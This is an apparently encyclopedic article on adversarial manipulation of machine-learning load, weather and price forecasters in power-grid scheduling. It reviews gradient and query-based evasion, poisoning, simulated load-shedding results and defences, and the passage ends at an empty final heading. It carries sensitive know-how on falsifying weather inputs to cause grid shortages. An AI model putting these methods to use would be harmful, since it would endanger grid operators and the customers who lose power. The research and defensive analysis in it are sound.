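# Adversarial manipulation of machine-learning forecasting and automated dispatch in power systems

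## How do forecasts become generator schedules, and what does it mean to attack one?

Adversarial manipulation of power-system forecasting means falsifying the data that a machine-learning model learns from or reads, so that the people and software relying on the model run the grid badly. Most of these models predict electricity demand, wind and solar output, or prices, but some newer ones propose or choose operating actions themselves. The subject combines power engineers' long-standing concern about the consequences of wrong forecasts with a younger field, adversarial machine learning. In a taxonomy of such attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)) describes that field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learning systems.

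### Why supply has to match demand at every moment

Grids can store only a portion of the electricity that customers use, and most customers pay a preset rate, so they do not cut back when wholesale prices rise. The *2024 Energy Primer* from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) explains that operators therefore have to match supply to demand continuously.

A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from NERC, the body that sets North American reliability standards, compares each interconnected grid to a single large machine in which all the generators turn in step, normally at a speed that gives 60 cycles per second. The machine speeds up when supply exceeds demand and slows down when supply falls short. Small deviations happen all the time, but a deep fall in frequency can end in cascading outages,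 so relays disconnect blocks of customers within seconds once frequency drops to a preset value. Deliberately disconnecting customers because supply cannot meet demand is called load shedding, and operators can also order it manually.

### One operating day

Scheduling starts the day before, with weather data. Weather affects demand more than any other factor, according to FERC, and it also determines the output of wind and solar plants. Clouds, for example, reduce the output of solar farms and make households with rooftop panels draw more from the grid. The operator uses weather data and past records to produce a load forecast, which predicts electricity demand, usually for the next hour to the next day, along with forecasts of wind and solar generation. A single false weather figure can therefore distort the forecasts of both demand and supply.

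The forecasts feed into unit commitment, the decision about which generators will run in each hour of the next day. In regions with organised markets, much of this decision happens in the day-ahead market. Generators submit offers and buyers submit bids, so the forecasts of utilities and traders affect the outcome along with the operator's own. Training slides from ERCOT (2023), which runs the grid in most of Texas, show the day-ahead market running from 10:00 to 13:30. A generator's offer there consists of a price for starting up, a price for running at minimum output, and a price curve for energy.

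Operators decide this early because many power plants take hours to start. About a quarter of US plants can go from cold shutdown to full output within an hour, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *About 25% of U.S. power plants can start up within an hour* (2020). Most hydroelectric turbines need less than ten minutes. Most combined-cycle gas plants, which made up the largest share of US capacity, need between one and twelve hours because they have to raise steam. Almost all nuclear plants and some coal plants need more than twelve hours. Such slow plants are becoming rarer, making up only 4% of the capacity that came online from 2010 to 2019.

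Committing too little or too much generation is hard to correct later. An operator who finds at noon that demand is running above the forecast cannot call on a steam plant that should have started before dawn. The operator must instead use spare output from plants already running, imports, or quick-start gas turbines, which burn more fuel for the same power, and shed load as a last resort. An operator who committed too much has already paid for the start-ups, and many units must then run for a minimum time at or above a minimum output. Forecasting too low is the more serious mistake because it can leave customers without power, while forecasting too high mostly wastes money, and an attacker can choose which of the two to aim for.

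Commitment and dispatch software solves an optimisation problem. With everything but the essentials removed, it looks like this:

$$\min_{P_1,\dots,P_n}\ \sum_i c_i(P_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i P_i=\hat{L},\qquad P_i^{\min}\le P_i\le P_i^{\max}$$

Here $P_i$ is the output of generator $i$, $c_i$ is its cost, and $\hat{L}$ is the forecast load. In a lecture, PJM (2024), a large grid operator in the eastern United States, gives the full version, which adds reserve requirements, transmission limits and limits on how fast a generator can change its output. Optimal power flow calculates the cheapest dispatch within line, voltage and generator limits. The problem includes no check on whether $\hat{L}$ is correct, so the solution is the cheapest schedule for whatever load is entered.

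The cost of an error in $\hat{L}$ depends heavily on whether it changes which plants are needed. A guide from FERC uses three hypothetical plants: A offers 600 megawatts (MW) at $50 per megawatt-hour, B offers 300 MW at $100, and C offers 150 MW at $150. The most expensive plant needed sets the price for all of them. If true demand is 890 MW, plants A and B suffice and the price is $100. A forecast of 910 MW is about 2% too high, but it brings in plant C and raises the price to $150. If true demand is 650 MW, a forecast of 850 MW is about 31% too high, but the price stays at $100 because A and B can still meet the forecast demand.

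Researchers usually report accuracy as MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of a forecast's error as a share of the true value:

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|L_t-\hat{L}_t|}{L_t}$$

Decision loss is the extra cost or unmet demand that results from acting on the wrong forecast. It can be far out of proportion to the forecast error, as the three plants show. An attack study that reports only MAPE shows how far the forecast moved, but not whether the change would have raised costs or left demand unmet.

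On the day itself, economic dispatch sets how much each running generator produces, every few minutes, to meet demand at least cost. New England's real-time market runs at five-minute intervals and clears a much smaller volume than the day-ahead market (Ferris, 2026, *Markets and Pricing*). Dispatch uses newer information than the day-ahead forecast and corrects much of its error, but only with generators that are already running or can start quickly.

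Faster mechanisms absorb what is left. NERC arranges them by how soon they act:

| Mechanism | Timescale | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | Spinning generators slow slightly and release stored energy |
| Primary control | 10–60 seconds | Governors, the speed controls on individual generators, adjust output without outside instruction |
| Secondary control | 1–10 minutes | Automatic generation control, a central program, sends selected generators new output signals |
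| Tertiary control | 10 minutes to hours | Operators deploy reserves and then restore them |

Reserve is generating capacity kept available beyond the forecast to cover errors and failures. Some comes from generators already running in step with the grid but below full output, and some from units that can start within ten or thirty minutes.

Inertia, governors and automatic generation control all respond to the measured state of the grid, chiefly its frequency and the flows between regions. None of them uses a load forecast, so a falsified forecast cannot directly change how they respond. But it can leave them short of capacity by causing operators to start too few generators, because a governor can raise the output only of a generator that is already running.

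### What a forecasting model computes

A load forecaster is a function. It takes in recent demand, weather and the calendar, and gives out future demand. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$\hat{L}_{t+k}=f_\theta(X_{t-H},\dots,X_t)$$

Each $X_t$ holds the load at time $t$, the temperature, and indicators such as the hour, the day of the week and whether it is raining. $H$ is how far back the inputs go, and $k$ is how far ahead the model predicts, typically between an hour and a day. $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts to make the average gap between the model's forecasts and the recorded loads as small as possible. The function can be a simple regression or a neural network. Researchers had already investigated neural networks for load forecasting in 1990,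 according to *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024).

The model in the 2019 set-up trains on recorded weather, but in operation it uses weather forecasts, which mostly come from an outside service. This matters for security because an operator can protect the model and its load records and still rely on outside data every day.

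Machine learning can also be used in the steps after forecasting. A learned solver is a neural network trained to reproduce the results of an optimal power flow calculation in less time. A learned controller, usually trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward), chooses grid actions based on observed conditions. Like a forecaster, both map inputs to outputs, so the same attack terms apply to them.

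### What it means to attack one

An evasion attack alters the inputs of a trained model to make its output wrong. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data so that the model itself is wrong. Both differ from the false-data attacks studied in older research, which target state estimation, the calculation of the grid's present condition from meter readings. State estimation relies on a physical model of the network, whereas evasion and poisoning attacks exploit a relationship that a model has learned from data.

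For evasion, nearly every study starts from some version of the same problem. Call the true inputs $x$ and the attacker's change to them $\delta$:

$$\max_{\delta}\ s\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$$

Among all changes no larger than $\varepsilon$, the attacker picks the one that moves the forecast furthest in the chosen direction. Setting $s=+1$ pushes the forecast up, and $s=-1$ pushes it down. The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make in a given study, and is often chosen so that the altered data look normal. The subscript $p$ determines how size is measured, so the budget may cap the largest single change, the sum of all the changes, or the number of values altered.

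*Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on power grids, defines the goal differently, as $\max_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$, where $L$ is the model's error and $y$ the correct output. This attacker wants the largest possible error, in either direction. An attacker may also want a particular wrong output. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) covers both cases for electricity prices, where the attacker tries to make a plant schedule its power purchases in hours that are actually expensive.

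To find a good $\delta$, attackers mostly use the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much, and in which direction, the forecast would change if each input rose slightly. Training also uses gradients, but it adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the error while the data stay fixed, whereas the attack holds $\theta$ fixed and adjusts the data to increase the error.

If the budget caps each single change at $\varepsilon$, the best small step moves every input by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient $g_i$. The forecast then shifts by roughly

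$$\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. Stronger versions repeat it in small steps and recompute the gradient each time, because a neural network's sensitivity to each input changes as the inputs change.

Small changes to a model's inputs can shift its forecast a lot because their effects add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a model reads 24 hourly temperatures, and a one-degree error in any of them moves the forecast by 10 MW, up for some hours and down for others. Random one-degree errors largely cancel out and typically shift the forecast by about 50 MW. An attacker who chooses the sign of each one-degree error can make them all push the forecast in the same direction, shifting it by 240 MW. A model that handles ordinary weather errors very well can therefore still be easy to manipulate.

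The budget is an imperfect stand-in for stealth, though, because it limits the size of a change but not its shape. A budget of one degree permits a temperature series that jumps up one hour and down the next, which a meteorologist might find odd even though no single value is. NIST describes a related problem in computer security, where attack methods borrowed from image recognition produced inputs that could not exist in practice.

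The method of attack also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute the gradient exactly. Chen and colleagues consider two methods for a black-box attack, where the attacker lacks that knowledge. The attacker can train a substitute model on similar data and attack that, hoping the result carries over, or can send the real model slightly different inputs and observe how its forecasts change. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) uses the second method and estimates the forecast's sensitivity to each input by setting that input slightly above and then slightly below its true value. This takes two queries per input, or 48 for a day of hourly temperatures, and requires an attacker who can query the model.

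Some attacks don't use the forecaster's gradients. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) tested one on an electricity-consumption forecaster over 50 samples and found errors in the same range as those from gradient attacks with small and moderate step sizes. The paper's explanation is that the forecaster behaves almost linearly around any given input, which helps make it accurate but also makes its forecasts easy to manipulate without knowing its internals.

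Papers on grid attacks use "black-box" more loosely than NIST does. NIST reserves the term for attackers with minimal or no knowledge, beyond perhaps the ability to send queries. The attacker in the 2019 study knows which family of model the operator uses and, in one scenario, also has substitute training data. NIST would call that gray-box. A successful black-box attack in a grid paper may therefore assume a fairly well-informed outsider.

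Poisoning is harder to compute. The attacker changes the training data, training then produces new parameters, and only those parameters determine the forecasts:

$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(\theta^*(\delta),x,y\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\delta)\ \text{results from training on the corrupted data}$$

In principle, every candidate change requires retraining the model. The attacker also needs access to the training records, but may not need any access on the day the damage occurs. Agah and colleagues found far less research on poisoning than on evasion in power systems, which they attribute to a common assumption that model training is secure.

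## How much of grid operation relies on machine learning today?

Machine learning is well established in forecasting and in the software that bids batteries into electricity markets, but it is rarely used to decide how a transmission grid runs. As of late 2026, some grid operators describe their own tools in detail, but much of the other evidence comes from vendors and the trade press. An announced partnership or pilot doesn't show that anyone relies on the output.

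The harm from a wrong output depends partly on whether a person or the software acts on it. NERC distinguishes three modes of operation. In decision support, the software supplies information and a person decides what to do. A co-pilot recommends specific actions, which the operator can accept or reject. In active control, the software carries out the action itself.

| Function | Stage in late 2026 | Closest NERC mode |
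|---|---|---|
| Load forecasting | Routine use | Decision support |
| Wind and solar forecasting | Routine use | Decision support, though some forecasts enter dispatch directly |
| AI weather models | Routine use at some weather services | Decision support |
| Price forecasting and battery bidding | Commercial use | Active control of the battery's bids |
| Dispatch and switching advice | Research and prototypes | Co-pilot |
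| Language-model assistants | Research and early pilots | Decision support |

A load forecast counts as decision support because operators can overrule it, but that label can understate the forecast's influence. Operators who see nothing odd in the forecast have no reason to intervene.

### Load forecasting

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (August 2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes two forecasting tools that ERCOT already uses. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, individually and in total. The other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, which are big customers, such as cryptocurrency mines, that can cut their consumption at short notice. Both tools update every hour and forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Staff read the results in an internal web application for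 analysing market problems, so the tools support staff decisions.

Each forecast averages the outputs of seven kinds of model, most of them built from decision trees. For some extreme weather, ERCOT adds a forecast from a long short-term memory network, a neural network designed for sequences. Averaging reduces the effect of errors unique to one model, but it can't remove a false input that all the models use.

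Neither tool produces the system-wide load forecast that feeds unit commitment. ERCOT's white paper names load forecasting as a possible use for many of the techniques it reviews, from linear regression to neural networks, but doesn't describe the model behind ERCOT's main forecast. The industry has worked with neural networks for a long time, so this omission isn't evidence that ERCOT doesn't use them. But an outsider can't tell from the white paper how closely the forecasting models in published attack studies resemble the one ERCOT uses.

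Utilities also forecast load to plan their power purchases and the running of their own plants. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting, describes a partnership between Google and Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, as part of a shift toward AI-driven forecasting. The partnership is evidence of adoption, but it does not show how much Santee Cooper's schedulers rely on the new forecasts. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) also lists demand forecasting among utilities' current uses of AI, along with deciding which equipment to maintain first.

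New forecasting tools can also change which data need protection. ERCOT warns that a machine-learning application may use data not previously considered sensitive. Once the application's output informs critical operating decisions, the operator may have to secure those data more tightly and arrange a backup source. For example, records once used only for billing or later analysis could become inputs to the next day's schedule.

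### Wind, sun and weather

Grid operators get forecasts of wind and solar output in more varied ways. In Great Britain, the National Energy System Operator has worked with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit whose neural networks use satellite images of clouds to predict solar output over the next few hours. Control-room staff weigh these forecasts with other information.

In Australia, the market operator AEMO lets wind and solar farms submit their own forecasts for each five-minute dispatch interval. Many farms buy these from specialist firms, some of which use machine learning. If a farm's forecasts pass AEMO's accuracy tests, the dispatch software uses them in place of AEMO's own. Nobody has time to examine each forecast before the software acts on it, so a forecasting model's output affects dispatch almost as directly as an instruction would.

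Machine learning is also now used to produce some of the weather forecasts that grid forecasts rely on. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a learned model, AIFS, operationally alongside its physics-based one. The physics-based model calculates how the atmosphere will change by solving equations for air movement, heat and moisture, while AIFS learned from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. AIFS still starts from an estimate of current conditions that conventional methods produce from observations.

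A grid operator can come to depend on machine learning without installing any if its weather supplier starts using it to produce forecasts. A list of the operator's own models would not show this dependence.

### Prices and battery bidding

Battery owners have the strongest reason to automate. A battery earns money by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, and energy sold now can't be sold later at a higher price. The owner therefore needs a price forecast and a rule for turning it into bids, and must constantly revise both in a five-minute market.

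Tesla sells bidding software called Autobidder and has used it at the Hornsdale Power Reserve, a large battery in South Australia. The software forecasts prices and submits bids without a trader approving each one. In NERC's terms this is active control, but only of one participant's bids. The market operator's dispatch software still selects which bids to accept, within the grid's limits.

System operators see this activity from outside. ERCOT's battery tool forecasts how much charge is available, and ERCOT lists predicting when batteries will charge and discharge as a further possible use of machine learning. It also suggests using customers' meter data to predict how demand will respond to prices. If operators adopt such tools, their models will forecast behaviour that other companies' models partly determine. An error in a widely used price forecast could then affect an operator's forecast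 for the next day even if all the inputs on its own systems are correct.

It is hard to establish how much bidding already works this way, because traders have a commercial reason to keep their methods private and a submitted bid looks the same whether a person, a fixed rule or a neural network chose it.

### Dispatch and switching

ERCOT still uses conventional optimisation to calculate dispatch in its real-time market. It lists machine learning only as a potential way to speed up security-constrained optimal power flow, a calculation whose solution must keep the grid within its limits even if a line or generator fails. The calculation takes so long that ERCOT has to restrict how many situations it studies in real time, and a faster one might allow a broader range of studies. ERCOT calls its assessment of the benefits and effort preliminary.

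Chinese researchers went further and by 2020 had installed a prototype reinforcement-learning system in the control centre of Jiangsu province's power company. It exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes and calculated control actions to keep voltages within limits and reduce transmission losses. Their work shows that a learned controller can run on live grid data, but a prototype is weak evidence about routine practice in China or anywhere else.

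Dispatch can be exposed to false data even without a learned model. When ERCOT's market validation team investigated abnormal real-time prices, it traced most of them to erroneous inputs to the dispatch software, from various sources. The team checks for such anomalies with fixed rules, a slow and error-prone process that could leave some problems undetected for more than six months.

ERCOT does not attribute these errors to an attacker, and an abnormal price does not necessarily mean that the grid was unsafe. But the errors show that wrong data can pass through ordinary checks, the same ones a stealthy attacker would face, and affect dispatch, sometimes without anyone noticing for months.

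ERCOT is developing a replacement that examines dispatch inputs and prices together. It combines statistical tests for outliers with several learned models, including long short-term memory networks and transformers, the type of neural network used in language models. Early results suggest it finds the causes of anomalies faster. Machine learning would check the dispatch data, and staff would still decide how to respond.

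### Language models in the control room

Large language models are the newest tools being considered for grid operation and the furthest from routine use. ERCOT says they could answer staff questions about operating guidelines and equipment, or read news and economic reports to improve demand forecasts. It says they could also interpret measurements from across the grid and recommend actions in an emergency, including load shedding.

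These roles carry very different risks. Staff have time to check a wrong answer about a maintenance schedule against the manual, but operators have little time to question a wrong recommendation to disconnect customers. A model that takes news as input would also give outsiders a new way to influence a forecast, through text that anyone can publish.

Research on using language models in the control room is recent. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) described its eGridGPT project as the first research effort to apply them to control-room decisions. The laboratory is now the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), and its *generative artificial intelligence for the power grid* still presents proactive, real-time operation as something generative models can help to achieve, rather than an established practice.

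Pilots have started with document analysis. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of Genie, a generative-AI product from the software company OATI, to analyse reports of equipment outages. Operators use such reports to judge which lines and generators will be available, so a bad summary could affect planning. The tool has no authority to switch equipment, so it counts as decision support.

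*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial published in July, surveys the research more broadly. It covers prototypes in which a language model plans a task and calls other software to complete it. According to the tutorial, such systems have barely reached engineering work that requires verified calculations. One reason is that a language model can describe an impossible dispatch as fluently as a workable one. Its training doesn't force its numbers to obey the laws of electrical flow or the limits of a power line, and an operator can't tell a correct figure from an invented one without rerunning the calculation.

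Rojas and colleagues propose to deal with this by having the language model interpret the request and choose the tools, while established solvers do the calculations and a separate check tests the result against physical and operating limits before anyone sees it. In one of their four case studies, an agent built this way tried to repair 39 simulated cases in which losing a piece of equipment pushed the grid outside its limits. It fully repaired 17 and reduced the total number of violations by 52.3%. That is useful to an engineer studying possible failures, but far short of what running a grid unattended would require.

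The check would also miss a false load forecast, because a schedule based on one can still satisfy every physical and operating limit in the model.

### Why adoption is slow, and how much outsiders can see

Jeremy Renshaw of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, told Utility Dive that executives who doubted AI five years earlier were now using it in innovative projects. But ERCOT says adoption in its own operations and planning is slow, partly because engineers find it hard to see why a model reached its result.

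More ordinary obstacles also slow ERCOT's adoption of machine learning. Its archives are large, but much of the data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard for other departments to reach. It has traditionally hired for expertise in power systems, so few of its staff are prepared to build machine-learning models. Security standards for critical grid equipment limit its use of cloud computing, which other industries rely on to train models, and buying equivalent computers is expensive. Models also need continual retuning as the grid changes. Poor records and frequent retraining could also make corrupted training data harder to spot.

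On September 17, 2026, the New York State Public Service Commission launched an audit of how electric, gas and water utilities use AI, according to Walton (2026), *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) reports that utilities must file twice a year and calls the requirement one of the first of its kind in the United States. Utilities must explain how they use AI and whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI. The first filings were due within 60 days, in mid-November. National Grid, one of the state's largest utilities, said it would provide an inventory of its AI use.

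Distinguishing conventional forecasting models from generative models is useful because they fail differently. Staff can later compare a conventional forecast with actual demand, while a generative model can produce a plausible but made-up explanation or source. Concerns about fabricated output and customer privacy contributed to the decision.

The filings may reveal less about the functions most relevant to grid manipulation. King (2026) reports in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* that the uses that prompted the decision were mainly facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. The requirement also applies to utilities, whereas a separate body, the New York Independent System Operator, commits and dispatches the state's generators. Battery traders and weather suppliers are also outside the group that Walton describes.

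An inventory records which models a utility has, but not what a model did on a particular day. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why. This is one person's judgement, though Wilden also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider deployment. If a forecast goes badly wrong, investigators need the exact inputs the model received and the version that was running. Without those records, they may be unable to tell manipulation from a faulty sensor or an ordinary bad forecast.

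## Can false weather data push a load forecast into a bad schedule?

It can in simulation. Researchers have changed the temperatures fed into a load forecasting model by a few degrees and left simulated grids short of power on a large share of days. The effect on a real grid would depend on how much spare capacity the operator holds and how late it can still start another plant.

### Four generators and one wrong forecast

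Suppose a grid has to serve 1,000 MW in a certain hour. The operator must decide the day before which of three slow units to start. Unit A can produce 600 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, B can produce 350 MW at $30, and C can produce 150 MW at $40. A fourth unit, D, can start within minutes but produces only 40 MW and costs $200 per megawatt-hour. The operator commits the cheapest slow units whose combined capacity covers the forecast plus a 3% reserve. For simplicity, the example ignores start-up costs and transmission lines.

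A correct forecast calls for 1,030 MW of capacity. A and B together have only 950 MW, so the operator commits C too. A and B then run at full output, C supplies the last 50 MW, and the hour costs

$$600\times 20+350\times 30+50\times 40=24{,}500\ \text{dollars}$$

Now an attacker pushes the forecast down by 10%, to 900 MW. The operator needs only 927 MW of capacity, so C stays off. When the true load of 1,000 MW arrives, the operator starts D, which raises supply to 990 MW, and sheds the remaining 10 MW. Generation costs $30,500 an hour, not counting the harm to customers who lose power.

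With a 6% reserve, the same false forecast requires 954 MW, which is 4 MW more than A and B can provide. C therefore stays on, nobody loses power, and the hour costs $24,500 as before.

The outcome changes abruptly because the operator can only switch a whole unit on or off. If $r$ is the reserve margin and $\hat{L}$ the forecast, C stays off whenever

$$(1+r)\,\hat{L}\le 950$$

With a 3% reserve, the load forecast leads to a bad schedule once it is about 7.8% too low. A 6% reserve raises that threshold to about 10.4%, which makes the attack harder, but an attacker who can lower the forecast by 11% can cause a bad schedule with either reserve.

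Pushing the forecast up wastes money instead. Suppose the true load is 900 MW and the attacker raises the forecast to 1,000 MW. The operator then starts C unnecessarily. If C can't run below 50 MW, it replaces 50 MW of cheaper power from B, which adds $500 an hour plus the cost of starting C.

### How far a few degrees moved the Swiss forecast

In 2019 Chen and colleagues published what they believed to be the first security study of load forecasting in power-system operation. They used Switzerland's hourly demand from January 2015 to May 2017 and day-ahead weather forecasts for cities including Zurich, Basel and Lucerne. They trained three neural networks on 80% of the data and kept the rest for validation and testing. The feed-forward network takes in all the past hours at once, while the recurrent network and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) take them in sequence.

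The attacker could alter only the temperatures, each by at most 4°F (about 2.2°C), and did not know the parameters of the operator's model. The researchers tested two black-box methods, one that used a substitute model and one that queried the real model. They thought an attacker could possibly query the real model because some companies sell forecasting as a service. Computing an attack with either method took less than 0.6 seconds on average on a laptop.

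The forecast errors, measured as MAPE, were:

| Forecaster | Clean temperatures | Attack through a substitute | Attack through queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Forecast errors grew six- to eightfold. Querying the target model worked better than using a substitute against all three models because it measures the real target's sensitivity instead of a copy's. Good accuracy on clean data offered little protection. The LSTM had the lowest error on clean data, but it did slightly worse than the recurrent network under the query attack.

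Swiss demand in the study normally ranged from 6,500 to 9,500 MW. Changing the temperature data by no more than 1°F moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours, and changes of up to 5°F moved it by more than 1,200 MW. Attacks that lowered the forecast, which is the more dangerous direction, generally caused larger percentage errors than attacks that raised it.

The researchers describe their weather data as day-ahead forecasts, which contain ordinary errors, so the models evidently coped with some inaccuracy. But the study includes no test with random temperature errors of up to 4°F, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the attacker's careful choice of errors and how much from models that overreact to temperature in general.

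### From a false forecast to missing power

Chen and colleagues tested how these errors would affect a grid using a simple model of a power system with seven generators, 11,900 MW of total capacity and a single national load. Software committed generators a day ahead, using the forecast plus a 3% reserve. It then dispatched them hour by hour against the true load, and shed load if they could not meet it. The attacker knew nothing about the generators and pushed the forecast as far as possible in one direction.

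The researchers used three randomly selected weeks to test attacks that raised the load forecast. Small temperature changes added little cost, mostly for extra generator start-ups. Larger changes sometimes produced an entirely different schedule, and on some days the added cost reached four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. If that is the increase for the whole day, it is roughly 17% to 21% of a normal day's costs.

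Attacks that lowered the forecast did more serious damage. Over 70 days, with changes of up to 4°F to the temperature data, the simulated power system shed load on 19 days (27%) when the attacker used a substitute model and on 22 days (31%) when the attacker used queries. The schedules also broke ramp limits, which cap how fast generators can change their output, on 90% and 86% of days respectively.

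One published example closely resembles the case of unit C. The false forecast led the software to leave a 1,500 MW generator off, and at midday the true load exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 MW. A 3% reserve on an 8,000 MW forecast is only 240 MW, so it could not fill the gap. In another, demand rose much more steeply in the early morning than the false forecast showed, and the committed generators could not increase their output fast enough.

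### How much of this was the attack's doing?

For the ten-week results, Chen and colleagues do not report how often the same system shed load or broke ramp limits with clean forecasts. This omission matters most for the ramp figures, because the dispatch model solves each hour separately and can't start raising output early to prepare for a steep rise in load. Seven generators operated this way might break ramp limits on many ordinary days, so the 86% to 90% can't all be attributed to the attack.

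Some load shedding might also have happened without the false data. With an average error of about 1.5%, even a forecast made from clean data will occasionally be more than 3% too low. This wouldn't always cause a shortage, because generators add capacity in large blocks, so the committed capacity often exceeds the requirement.

An extended study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), partly fills the gap. It used Swiss load data with two standard test grids, one with 14 buses (points where lines, generators or customers connect) and the other with 118. Unlike the first system, these grids had transmission limits and a separate forecast for each load. The researchers state that no shedding occurred with clean forecasts, so the attacks caused all the shedding they report on these grids. They give no such baseline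 for ramp violations.

The attacker in this version could falsify only some of the local forecasts. An attacker who knew the grid's layout used a search that picked out loads near generators or lines already close to their limits, while one who didn't chose loads at random. Knowing the layout and changing forecasts by up to 5°F, the attacker caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days on the 14-bus grid. Falsifying the forecast for a single load was enough to cause it on more than 40 days. Random choices worked less well but still caused shedding. For the 118-bus grid, Chen and colleagues show only a one-day example, in which an attack on a few local forecasts led to overloaded lines and shedding.

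Adding a network therefore didn't eliminate the problem. But both studies count the days with shortages, not the size or length of the shortages, so a day on which the simulated grid was slightly short for an hour counts the same as one on which a large part of the country lost power.

The biggest simplification in both simulations is that nobody could correct the schedule. Only the generators committed the day before could respond to the actual load, with no equivalent of unit D and no second round of commitment. Each test grid had more than 1.5 times as much generating capacity as its yearly peak demand, so the shortages occurred because plants were switched off. Real operators update their forecasts and can commit more units during the day. The results are therefore better read as the share of days on which the day-ahead plan would have failed without intervention than as the share on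 which customers would have lost power.

The tests also favored the attacker. In the first study, the substitute model learned from the same data as the operator's model, and the researchers acknowledge that less data, or different data, could weaken the attack. The query attack avoids this problem but requires access to the operator's forecaster. The researchers claim the attack would escape notice because the changes are limited in size and the temperature curves look similar before and after. They did not run the altered temperatures through a detector or compare them with a second weather supplier's forecast.

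### Keeping the false data consistent

A forecasting model that runs every hour uses the same past measurement in many forecasts. Today's noon reading, for example, is the newest input at noon and the second newest at one o'clock. Many published attacks calculate a separate set of changes for each forecast, so they can require the noon reading to have one false value in the first forecast and a different one in the next. But an attacker can't keep rewriting a stored measurement without raising suspicion.

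In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) tested attacks that could give each hour only one false value. Where an existing attack called for conflicting values, they chose one at random. The attacks could change each reading by up to 10%. On one electricity-consumption dataset, seven existing attacks raised the average squared error of four modern forecasters by only 1.1% to 8.4%, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the models.

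Choosing at random is a crude fix. Su and colleagues designed a better attack, which sets each measurement's false value based on every forecast that measurement will enter. On data from electricity transformers, it raised squared error by an average of 10.9%, compared with 6.4% for the best older method.

Both figures are far smaller than the sixfold to eightfold increase in the Swiss study, but the studies are hard to compare. Su and colleagues attacked the measured series itself, with no weather inputs, and predicted the next 96 hours, a harder task in which the error is probably larger even without an attack. Their attacks also aimed for error in any direction, rather than a push in one direction. The consistency rule also applies less strictly to weather forecasts than to past measurements, because suppliers routinely revise their predictions for a given hour. Still, the Swiss attack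 was also formulated one forecast at a time, without requiring a temperature to stay the same from one forecast to the next, so its results may be too high for an attacker who has to keep a consistent record.

### What a false forecast costs over a whole season

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility*, studied costs over a longer period, using 2012 data from Texas. The paper presents the attacker as a customer who tampers with data for financial gain, knows the forecasting model completely, and can alter past load readings as well as temperatures. Changes of up to 5% raised generation costs over a quarter by about 17%, and by 23% in the case with the most wind and solar power.

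The paper gives the 17% increase as $20 million in the abstract and $200 million in the main text. The larger figure is more plausible. If Texas demand averaged even 30,000 MW, a $20 million increase would imply that generation normally costs less than $2 per megawatt-hour, while a $200 million increase would imply about $18.

Most of the damage occurred in a small number of hours, a pattern that an average over the quarter hides. With changes of up to 3%, the attack made little difference to costs in most hours and lowered them in some. The worst losses came mainly between 11:00 and 19:00 in September and October, when demand was high and additional power was expensive.

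The cost model probably exaggerates the harm from forecasts that are too high. It assumes that generators produce the full forecast amount and that any power the battery can't absorb is wasted. In practice, dispatch would turn the generators down, and the operator would mainly pay for unnecessary start-ups and inefficient running. But the model leaves out unit commitment and transmission limits, so it can't represent a shortage caused by a plant that nobody started. In the model, a forecast that is too low only leads to purchases of more expensive power.

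Li and colleagues propose batteries as a physical defence. Under a simple rule, the battery charges when the forecast is too high and discharges when it is too low. With a battery of 16,000 MW, about a fifth of the peak demand in the data, costs rose only slightly as the attack grew stronger. Unlike a filter that looks for false data, the battery helps with any forecast error, whether or not anyone recognises an attack.

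The battery worked best when the errors alternated between too high and too low, because it could recharge between shortages. During one 500-hour period in the study, most of the errors were in the same direction. An attacker who kept the forecast too low could drain the battery, leaving it unable to cover further shortages. The study didn't test this strategy, because its attack was designed only to make the error as large as possible in either direction. The cost comparison also leaves out the price of the battery.

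### Restoring power after a blackout

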